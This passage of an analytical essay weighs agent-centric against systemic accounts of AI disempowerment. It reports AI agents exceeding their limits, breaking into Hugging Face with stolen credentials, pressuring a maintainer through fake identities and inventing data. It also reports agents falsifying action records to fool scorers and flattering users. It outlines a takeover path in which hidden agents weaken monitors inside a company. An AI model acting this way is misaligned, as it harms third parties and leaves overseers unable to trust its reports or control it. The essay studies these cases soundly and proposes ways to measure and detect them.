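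At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

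### Motive, concealment and refusal

Two weeks after the attack, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking and had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues' findings contradict the first claim and complicate the second.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, but understanding the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI assistant classified the motives and the investigators did not check its work closely, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the agents' plans and messages show the same overall pattern.

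The agents also knew they were exceeding their task. One noted that its instructions covered only the program it had been given, and another wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% made the record show something that had not happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word and appeared to print another. The agents' stated reason was always to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. When they did, they were usually trying to mislead Hugging Face, for example by giving malicious code a bland description.

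This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a human investigator would read the same records. An agent that learned to falsify them to fool a scorer would also have learned how to fool the investigator. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but they may have missed some because good forgeries are hard to detect.

A few agents held back. One came across another agent's uploads to Hugging Face, decided that they were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another realised that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third had got into an email account and asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. One of the leading attackers vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a real person), and the agent dropped the idea.

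None of the agents told a human about the problem. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting it was not their job, and some saw no way to report it and did not look for one.

### Other incidents, and where they happened

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 test runs with seven models on two cybersecurity challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

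In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* says that agents created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) considers this the clearest example it has seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an AI agent against a real person without specific instructions to do it. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Neither of the companies that developed the models sells its model in that form.

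Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Axios reports that Meta has also admitted its models hacked real systems during testing.

In September, OpenAI published six further cases of what it calls misalignment, meaning behaviour that it or a user did not want. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes most of them. When a task is too long for a model to hold in memory, the model writes a summary and continues from that. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies added instructions to these summaries to hide their mistakes from the user, and in some cases to invent missing data. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints. In another case, a model looking up earnings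 figures for a Californian county used someone's exposed access key without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for.

The other cases were milder or more familiar. An unreleased model that was asked to cite a web page for a list of lakes uploaded its own file to the internet to cite. Models in separate training runs left messages for one another in an internal software repository while looking for missing files. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* also describes agents that shared files through a public website although their task allowed only local files.

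OpenAI had also described incidents during its staff's use of a model in July. The newsletter thezvi credits the company with pausing internal use to build new safeguards, but argues that a model getting around its restrictions to finish a task is the most classic alignment failure.

| Incident | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Evaluation, after similar behaviour in training | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI |
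| AISI's cybersecurity challenges | Evaluation | Attempts on real targets failed |
| Anthropic's breaches | Evaluation | Models breached three organisations |
| Meta's breaches | Evaluation | Models hacked real systems |
| OpenAI's July disclosure | Internal use | OpenAI paused internal use and added safeguards |
| OpenAI's six September cases | Training, in at least three of them | Hidden mistakes, invented data, unauthorised uploads and messages |

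None of these incidents clearly involves a finished product used by a customer. They are therefore weak evidence of how often agents sold today will disobey the companies that buy them, especially since several of the tests had safety filters switched off.

These incidents bear more directly on the agent-centric account, because a takeover could begin inside an AI company before it releases a product. The systemic account is mostly about what happens after institutions come to rely on products that work. A company looking for misconduct in its own test environments will not find a ministry whose staff no longer know how to assess tax returns. Incident reports would therefore favour the agent-centric account to some extent even if both dangers were equally real, because of where people are looking.

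### The agent-centric reading

Cotra's interpretation of the Hugging Face attack is much more alarming than the joint report's, though she says it is only her personal view. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. She thinks the attack was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, based on how many agents cooperated, how long and ambitious their projects were, and how much effort they put into hiding what they did.

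She argues that another jump of the same size might lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expects the leading agents to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden group could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems that monitor it, and gain control of the company as staff hand over more of the work. It could seize power over society later, once governments and armies depended on the same AI systems. Her agent-centric scenario therefore depends on much of the delegation that the systemic account describes.

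The attack does counter one doubt about that scenario. Hägele and colleagues had found that models' mistakes grew more erratic the longer the models worked, but here hundreds of agents pursued one wrong goal for days. They passed it on when their time ran out and invented rules for dividing up the work. The message board may have kept them on that goal where a single agent would have drifted, but future agents could build message boards too.

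Cotra's "half of the way" is harder to assess. Much of the difference from earlier cases is scale, which came partly from the test. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once, given many of them impossible tasks and left them a way to find each other. An agent with the same inclinations, working alone for an hour, might have produced another ordinary case of reward hacking. The agents' willingness to give up their own chances for the group is more surprising, although a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. That training might also explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions.

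### The systemic reading

The same events can also be described as a series of decisions by people. OpenAI ran a test with many impossible tasks on models with reduced safeguards. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool detected agents using an improvised message board, and The Next Web reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

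Agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Willison (2026) suspects that training is the key to what went wrong, and points to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts tasks that a program can mark, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. If the program checks only the result, undetected cheating earns the same reward as an honest solution.

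In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, in this case between the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's wishes. Companies have commercial reasons to train for persistence, because customers want agents that finish difficult work. The same persistence may keep an agent from giving up on an impossible task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw a small version of this in the laboratory, where agents broke rules most often after the official route was blocked.

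The Hugging Face attack resembles the Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss. Investigators of the crash established why engineers had switched off the emergency brake, but in the Hugging Face case no independent investigator has examined why staff let the test continue, or whether they were in a hurry. Those questions were outside Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI. Competition plausibly caused the carelessness, but that is still an inference.

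It is also a fairly narrow version of the systemic account. If a more cautious decision on 27 June would have prevented the attack, then changing one company's behaviour would have made a large difference, and by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test the cause was not mainly structural. The structural claim would be that any company careful enough to prevent such incidents falls behind less careful competitors.

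### Four questions about the attack

Both readings fit the main facts, so it helps to ask about details on which they differ.

The agents were nearly always trying to get a pass mark on ExploitGym, which OpenAI had given them. Some kept contributing to the group's project after they had given up on passing themselves, or set up scripts to send information to the other agents after their own shutdown. The project continued after many of its agents had been shut down. But its purpose was still to get tasks marked as passed, and the investigators did not report any agents pursuing an aim unrelated to the test. This is much weaker evidence than the hidden, lasting aims in the earlier table of warning signs.

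The agents sought access that their task did not permit, which is power-seeking as defined at the start. They collected credentials, broke into shared systems and gained administrator rights over OpenAI's software store. It is less clear whether they wanted to keep this access. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, one agent decided to wait, and another told the board that this line of work was finished. An agent that valued access for its own sake might have tried harder to get back in. However, agents continued to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, and the investigation did not cover those days, when attempts at lasting access would be most likely to show up.

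Anthropic's and Meta's models have also attacked real systems, so the problem isn't peculiar to OpenAI. Both accounts predict this, because competing companies may take the same shortcuts, and capable agents may find the same steps useful whoever trains them. AISI's incident is slightly more informative. AISI is a government body that sells no products, and its agents still misbehaved, so agents can misbehave without commercial pressure on the people running the test. But the models came from companies that compete with each other. Separating the two explanations would require a capable model from a developer under no commercial pressure, and no such model exists.

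One technical fix failed within days. The agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages on it. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had set up two new message boards. The agents had no messages from the old board to guide them, so the behaviour must have come from the models and their circumstances. By 13 July they had administrator rights again. A technical fix also cannot fully explain the end of the attack on Hugging Face, which owed much to the unexplained stop on 12 July.

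OpenAI has since put more effort into training agents to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. If agents trained this way leave impossible tasks alone, even in situations unlike those in training, the attack will look like a serious but fixable fault, and it will be weaker evidence for either account. If the agents instead get better at cheating unnoticed, that would support the agent-centric account. If the training works but companies weaken it because customers prefer agents that never give up, that would support the systemic account.

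For now, the attack favours the agent-centric account, by a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2. Coordinated, deliberate rule-breaking with attempts at concealment is clearly more likely if that account is right, but it is still fairly likely under the systemic account, which allows for faulty agents, especially at companies in a hurry. The incidents at AISI, Anthropic and Meta should each add much less than another factor of 2, because they involve similar models trained in similar ways on similar kinds of test.

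### What companies report

Until September, OpenAI mostly published such cases when it had collected several or was releasing a new model. Under its new scheme, any employee can flag a case for publication, and technical staff decide whether to publish it. The company will publish cases even if it hasn't fully fixed them. Each report covers what happened, what harm it did and how OpenAI found out. Publication could take months under the old approach. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of the invented earnings figures to 25 May, almost four months before the company published the case.

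Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition used. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and the company knew but said nothing until Reuters reported it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. That may be reasonable by a security team's definition, since nobody had stolen anything important, but the case should be on record for researchers studying whether agents exceed their tasks.

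OpenAI wants to agree on more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Criteria that separated what an agent did from the damage it caused would help in comparing the two accounts. A failed attempt to deceive a software maintainer is harmless but gives evidence about the agent's aims. An agent might also lose a customer's database because it misread an instruction, which is harmful but gives almost no such evidence.

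### Why the number of incidents is not a rate

OpenAI warned that its six cases, a first selection, "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models", ITPro reports. The company gives priority to reporting new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions. Reports of a particular kind of misconduct could therefore fall even as it became more common, because it would no longer be new.

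Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents attempted. If a company confirms 6 incidents in a million tasks one year and 12 in four million the next, the number of incidents has doubled but the rate has halved. A sharp fall in misconduct while delegation grows was one of the earlier warning signs in favour of the systemic account, and nobody can tell from a list of cases alone whether this is happening.

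The share of agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 700 attackers were probably no more than a few per cent of the total. But most of the others never found the message board, and over 90% of the agents active on it when the attack began took part. The second figure is more worrying than the first, which only describes what happened in one badly isolated test, because it comes closer to how these agents behave when they have both an opportunity and other agents around them.

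Nearly all of the 700 attackers were copies of one model reading the same messages, so they don't amount to 700 separate pieces of evidence. After the first hundred joined, the next six hundred added little to what people knew about AI in general.

AISI reported both the number of runs with misbehavior and the total, 10 out of 122, or about 8%. That rate is an average over seven very different models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions in a single run, and the other five models never misbehaved. If AISI divided the runs equally, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in roughly half of its runs. If Mythos 5 had more runs than the others, its rate could be much lower. The 8% also applies only to agents working on cybersecurity challenges with open internet access and some filters off.

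There is hardly any comparable information for ordinary customers. OpenAI monitors some agents that developers build on its models, and can stop a conversation if it sees a possible problem. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells those developers that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. The monitoring can miss real problems and flag legitimate work, so the number of flags would not give the rate of misconduct.

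A company could estimate its agents' rate of misconduct much more accurately by publishing how many tasks they attempted and how many of those were impossible, with separate figures for training, evaluation, internal use and customers. People would then review a random sample of tasks, including ones that raised no flag, and the company would report how many showed confirmed misconduct. It could also slip staged cases into the sample to see how many the reviewers caught. If they caught half, a confirmed rate of 1 in 10,000 would suggest a true rate of about 2 in 10,000, provided real misconduct is no harder to spot than staged misconduct.

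## Delegation of decisions to AI by people, firms and governments

Even if every AI agent did its work honestly, people could lose influence by handing over decisions they can't later reclaim. Most figures on delegation measure how much people use AI. Supporters of both accounts expect that use to grow, and so do optimists, who think AI will make people richer and leave them in charge.

Whether people could still get a different result if they wanted one is more informative than how much they use a system. A man on holiday follows a navigation app all day, but he can ignore it and stop for lunch. A delivery driver follows the same app, but her employer fines her if she leaves the route. They use the app equally, but only the driver has lost influence over where she goes, and her employer has gained it.

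### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its main concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive.

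Suppose five people award research grants by majority vote. Any three of them can decide the outcome, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Each person belongs to only six of them, so nobody is indispensable.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI could change these features. The committee can illustrate all three, although the example and its numbers are not theirs.

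In *human disenfranchisement*, the decision remains entirely human, but fewer people share it. If an AI system takes over the committee's background reading, two members may leave without anyone replacing them. Any two of the remaining three can then decide, so the committee has three minimal coalitions of two people each.

In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the group that decides. If all five people stay and two AI systems get votes, a majority is four out of seven. This gives 35 minimal coalitions, of which only five contain no AI. Three people who agree now need a fourth vote to win. If the two AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, two people who agree with them can outvote the other three.

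In *AI agenda control*, the AI has no vote but chooses the options. Suppose the committee can fund a telescope, a vaccine or a dictionary, and its members rank them like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Telescope | Vaccine | Dictionary |
| Two people | Vaccine | Dictionary | Telescope |
| One person | Dictionary | Telescope | Vaccine |

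The telescope would beat the vaccine by three votes to two, the vaccine would beat the dictionary by four to one, and the dictionary would beat the telescope by three to two. An AI system that shortlists two proposals can therefore choose the winner by choosing which one to leave out, even though all five people vote exactly as they wish. If it drops the dictionary, the telescope wins, and if it drops the telescope, the vaccine wins.

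To get a particular proposal funded, three people now also need the AI to shortlist it, so the AI belongs to every minimal coalition. Counting coalitions only at the final vote would miss this change, because any three people can still decide between the two shortlisted proposals. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options they never see.

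### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The grant committee would reach this state if its members let one AI system make all the awards and only signed the letters themselves.

The committee would also reach it if the chair made every decision herself and used AI to do the other four members' work. The number of coalitions would be the same in both cases, but the second case is power concentration. The number and size of the coalitions can therefore show that most people have lost power, but we can't tell who has gained it without knowing who is in each coalition.

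In the interview, Boudreaux describes an end state in which AI systems hold the power, and gives three reasons why people might not get it back. The AI systems would have to agree to return it. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

The reasons people might be unable to take decisions back from AI separate the two accounts quite well. An AI system that refuses to return power when its operator wants it back is seeking power in the way the agent-centric account predicts. Lost skills and high costs fit the systemic account, because they could keep people from taking decisions back even if every AI system complied. A study of institutions that had tried to take decisions back could therefore record which of the three obstacles they met.

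The model describes formal power better than it describes how much influence a vote has. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisions about democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The grant committee would satisfy a rule requiring five human votes even while the AI picked every winner. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that researchers measure which alternatives reach people, and that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Organisations could test this with a yearly switch-off drill like the one described earlier.

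### Override rates, time and scope

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and room they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. He cares most about the trend, since each step may be sensible by itself. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making, alongside existing tests for cyberattacks and biological risks.

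An override rate is easy to misread. In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and officials overrule only those that are wrong.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overruled | Override rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 | 400 | 4% | 80% |
| Fifth year, if the AI has improved | 100 | 80 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Fifth year, if officials check less | 500 | 80 | 0.8% | 16% |

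The override rate falls from 4% to 0.8% in both versions of the fifth year. In the first, claimants get better decisions and officials are as alert as before. In the second, officials approve wrong decisions about 420 people a year. Optimists expect the first version and supporters of the systemic account worry about the second, but a regulator who collected only override rates couldn't tell which had happened.

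The office could find out by inserting recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officials catch. If they catch few, it should also check whether the AI summarized each case accurately. Accurate summaries that the officials had no time to read would support the systemic account, while summaries that the AI had falsified against the office's wishes would support the agent-centric one.

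The other two indicators have similar problems. An official who spends one minute on a claim instead of ten may have a better summary or a higher quota. It would help to know whether she can take ten minutes when she wants to, and whether anyone penalises her for it. Scope matters most when one system controls several stages of the same decision. If it assesses claims, writes the summaries and sorts the appeals, it can hide its mistakes from the people who are supposed to correct them.

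### What people hand over in private

The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors did the research at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

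They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe the land is only scrub. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really agree. Or she might know what she thinks but, because she is busy, ask the chatbot to write her public comment and submit something that doesn't express her view.

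A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. The researchers did not read the private conversations themselves. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

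Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for example when a chatbot confirmed a user's delusions or gave fabricated information. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

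Although severe cases are a small share of conversations, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The estimate assumes that the chatbot's users and behaviour resemble Claude's, and the researchers expect large differences between companies.

The exact rates are uncertain because such rare events are hard to count. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations "severe", about 750 of those would be false alarms. Agreement within one level can't rule this out, since a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would still count as agreement. The rates could also be too low, because the screening step lost about a tenth of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, and people who regret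 following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and under 1% for software. Some users asked for a complete script for talking to a partner, sent it and came back for the next message. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

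Anthropic emphasises in its summary that users in these conversations actively asked for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them with little resistance. Claude does not appear to have been seeking power. The most common cause of distorted beliefs was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A sycophantic model does what the user wants in the moment, but may be misaligned with what the user wants a week later and with what Anthropic says it wants.

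### Why user satisfaction is a poor guide

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

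This is relevant to the systemic account because a company that trained its AI to maximise such ratings might make users more dependent on it without intending to. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 answers to each. A preference model, which predicts what people will like and serves as a reward in training, then picked the answer it scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones.

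That rate did not rise, though it should have if ordinary commercial training simply rewarded dependence. However, the preference model also did little to discourage such answers. Anthropic had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a company that relied on raw ratings might get a worse result.

Disempowerment potential also appears to be increasing. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose throughout the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise is partly due to users talking more about sensitive subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and fell towards the end of the year.

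The researchers can't explain the rise. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model would probably cause a sudden change. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Fewer people may also have reported simple failures as models got better at basic tasks, which would make worrying conversations a larger share of those with ratings. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that people are giving up more of their judgement.

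The study's vivid descriptions of user behaviour also need some caution, because Claude wrote them by summarising groups of similar conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which covers what appears to be a later version of the same tool, warns that such descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". It also warns that Claude will report problems if a question forces it to find one in every conversation. Sharma and colleagues' ratings allowed the answer "none", so the rates should be less affected than the descriptions.

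Users who feel more capable may not have gained any influence. Ethnographers studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants consistently associated long-term use with gains in their own agency, and these gains often mattered more to them than doubts about accuracy. The ethnographers warned that a psychological boost may not bring material benefits or lasting abilities.

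For example, a tenant who has never dared to complain might use a chatbot to write a firm letter about her broken boiler. She feels more powerful, and she is more powerful if the landlord repairs the boiler. But if every tenant sends such letters and the landlord has an AI system answer them politely, she may feel just as powerful and still have no heating. A survey of how powerful she feels would not distinguish these two outcomes.

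Sharma and colleagues don't claim to measure gradual disempowerment. By their definition, a citizen who understands her situation and acts on her values is situationally empowered, even if her government ignores her. They connect situational disempowerment to gradual disempowerment through competition. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams have stopped using their own judgement, more and more of the economy's work could reflect values that nobody holds.

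That is a plausible step in the systemic argument, but the conversations don't show it happening. They show that people will voluntarily give up judgement and often enjoy doing so. The systemic account requires this and the agent-centric account allows it, so the likelihood ratio only slightly favours the systemic account. The low rate of severe cases also fits the optimists' view.

### Delegation at work

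Workers delegate more when the product makes it easy. Anthropic's 2026 Economic Index report rates how much each session leaves to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work by itself for hours, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for other long-running tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task, and the rest because they used the tools for different tasks.

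A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose Anthropic's most capable models, but this doesn't explain the gap, since sessions on Sonnet alone still differed by 0.26 points. So people may hand over more decisions because of how the product is designed, rather than because they have deliberately decided to trust AI more.

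The blog figures show that writers use AI more, but not whether they have lost influence over what they publish. A writer who sends one prompt may include detailed instructions, rewrite half of the result or throw it away. Judging her influence would require knowing how often she changes or rejects the draft, and whether she notices when it misstates her opinion.

Some of the evidence counts against steadily growing dependence on AI. In work conversations from chat and Cowork, tasks from higher-paid occupations involved about one and a half times as many rounds of discussion as tasks from lower-paid ones. Claude also wrote more per round on the higher-paid tasks, so people did not become less involved as it did more. Anthropic inferred the occupation from the task and may have been wrong about who was asking.

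Experienced users also seem to keep more control than beginners. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, a Decoder article on data from February 2026, reports that long-standing users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just give Claude an instruction, and more likely to refine the result with it. They also succeeded about 4 points more often, even after adjustment for task type, model and country. If using AI made people passive, one would expect the opposite. But early adopters may always have been more engaged than later ones, and only a study that followed the same people over time could show whether experience explains the difference.

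In the Economic Index survey of about 9,700 users, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. People who delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and that skills could still be eroding. The respondents were also unusual, as about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. A better test would be to ask some of them to do a familiar task without AI, and to do it again a year later.

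### Whether firms could reverse course

Companies that redesign work around AI can find it harder to go back. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Because the study covered only existing customers, it would have missed firms that had tried AI and given it up, whose experience could show how difficult withdrawal is.

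An insurer that gives its claims handlers an AI assistant can cancel the subscription and carry on much as before. If it has instead rebuilt each job around supervising AI agents, it might need to hire and train staff before it could cancel. How much firms reorganise around AI is therefore more relevant to lost influence than how many subscriptions they buy.

But a firm may be unable to give up a technology and still control it. Few factories could go back to working without electricity, yet their owners still decide what they make. For the insurer, the more important test would be whether its managers can change what the agents do. They might order the agents to pay doubtful claims below £200 and see whether customers receive the money. If they can't make this happen because nobody understands the claims process any more, they have lost influence over their own company. If they could do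 it but the firm would lose too many customers to cheaper rivals, competition has limited their choices, as the systemic account predicts.

Firms that depend on AI may also become more dependent on the company that supplies it. If the insurer could replace Claude with a rival model in a week, it would have some protection if its supplier raised prices or changed how the model treated claims. If it couldn't switch, some of the insurer's influence would have passed to the people who run the AI company. That would favour the power concentration account, but usage statistics would look the same in either case.

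### Delegation inside an AI company

An AI company uses AI more heavily than most of its customers do, so it may be an early example of what other companies will experience. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code and processed more contracts per person, and sales representatives closed more sales. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools.

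These are the company's figures about its own product, and an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. The six-to-one ratio is also weak evidence about control, because someone who works far fewer hours than others can still make the main decisions, as a film director does with a crew.

Another of their findings comes closer to measuring control. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. If the agents' output doubled and people read no faster, reading it all would take the whole week and leave no time to decide what to do about it.

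Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". They build tools that make the agents' activity visible, and they monitor the pipelines in which agents work. This need not mean that they have lost influence. A manager with a large staff also relies on summaries, spot checks and people who will tell her when something has gone wrong, rather than reading every email.

The comparison works less well if AI also writes the summaries. An employee who reads only what an agent has marked as important is like the grant committee with its shortlist, because the agent chooses what she gets to approve or reject. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were in a similar position when they delegated most of their reading to assistants running on one of the models involved.

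Heavy delegation inside an AI company matters to both the agent-centric and systemic accounts. In Cotra's takeover scenario, AI agents exploit the staff's growing reliance on them. In the systemic account, competition can reduce oversight even without such agents. If human attention limits how much a company can produce, a competitor that checks less of its agents' work can produce more, which puts pressure on more careful companies to check less too.

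Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, so at least one company faces pressure to check less. It's unclear whether checking less would benefit a company, since one that released a model with a serious hidden flaw might lose much more than it had saved. To find out, researchers could compare teams that check different amounts of their agents' work and track their output and serious mistakes over several years. Planting a few flaws in each team's code would show whether the summaries and spot checks catch them.

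Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. This may mean that people are moving to the decisions that matter most, that the company will have fewer people who can tell whether an agent's technical work is sound, or both. Asking new staff to find faults in an agent's work without AI help would show how much of that ability had been lost.

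### Governments

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, described earlier, also involved delegation, although it predates today's AI agents. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, the automated systems tracked benefits with minimal human intervention, and more than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud.

In the terms of Moon and Boudreaux's model, an algorithm that scores families for risk has some control over the agenda, because officials are more likely to investigate the families it ranks as high risk. Officials may keep the formal power to clear everyone on the list. Judging how much that power mattered would require knowing how many families they cleared before the scandal became public, how long they spent on each file, and how many frauds they missed among families the algorithm never flagged.

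The accused parents lost nearly all influence over their own cases for a time, but the public could still hold the government responsible. The systemic account requires the public to lose its influence too, so this episode is poor evidence that people can't regain lost influence.

Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Politicians have long had speechwriters, so this practice by itself shows only that AI is taking over some of the speechwriters' work. It would matter more if members began to argue for things they had not believed before they asked AI for a draft.

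A parliament could test this by asking volunteers to record their positions on a bill before consulting an AI system, then comparing those positions with the speeches they gave. Boudreaux uses a version of this method, setting out his own ideas before he asks a model anything because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Researchers could also count how many successful amendments to legislation came from members and how many were already in the AI's draft.

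Suppose an AI system recommends bail decisions and judges follow it 97% of the time. If judges who depart from the recommendation must write a long explanation and risk blame for any later crime, the 3% would understate how often they think it is wrong. A court could have some judges record a decision before seeing the recommendation. The difference between first and final decisions would show how much the AI influenced them, and later outcomes would show whether it improved their decisions.

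In military decisions, time may matter more than the formal right to refuse. If an officer must approve every target but has only twenty seconds to do so, she may not be able to check anything. More time would restore her influence only if she also had a source of information other than the system that proposed the target. Her commanders may feel unable to give her more time if an enemy's weapons respond faster. That pressure would support the systemic account even if every weapon obeyed its orders.

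### The data that would separate the accounts

Companies and governments could record several things that would distinguish the accounts better than another survey of how many people use AI. The table lists what we would expect under each account.

| Measurement, as people delegate more | If optimists are right | If the systemic account is right | If the agent-centric account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
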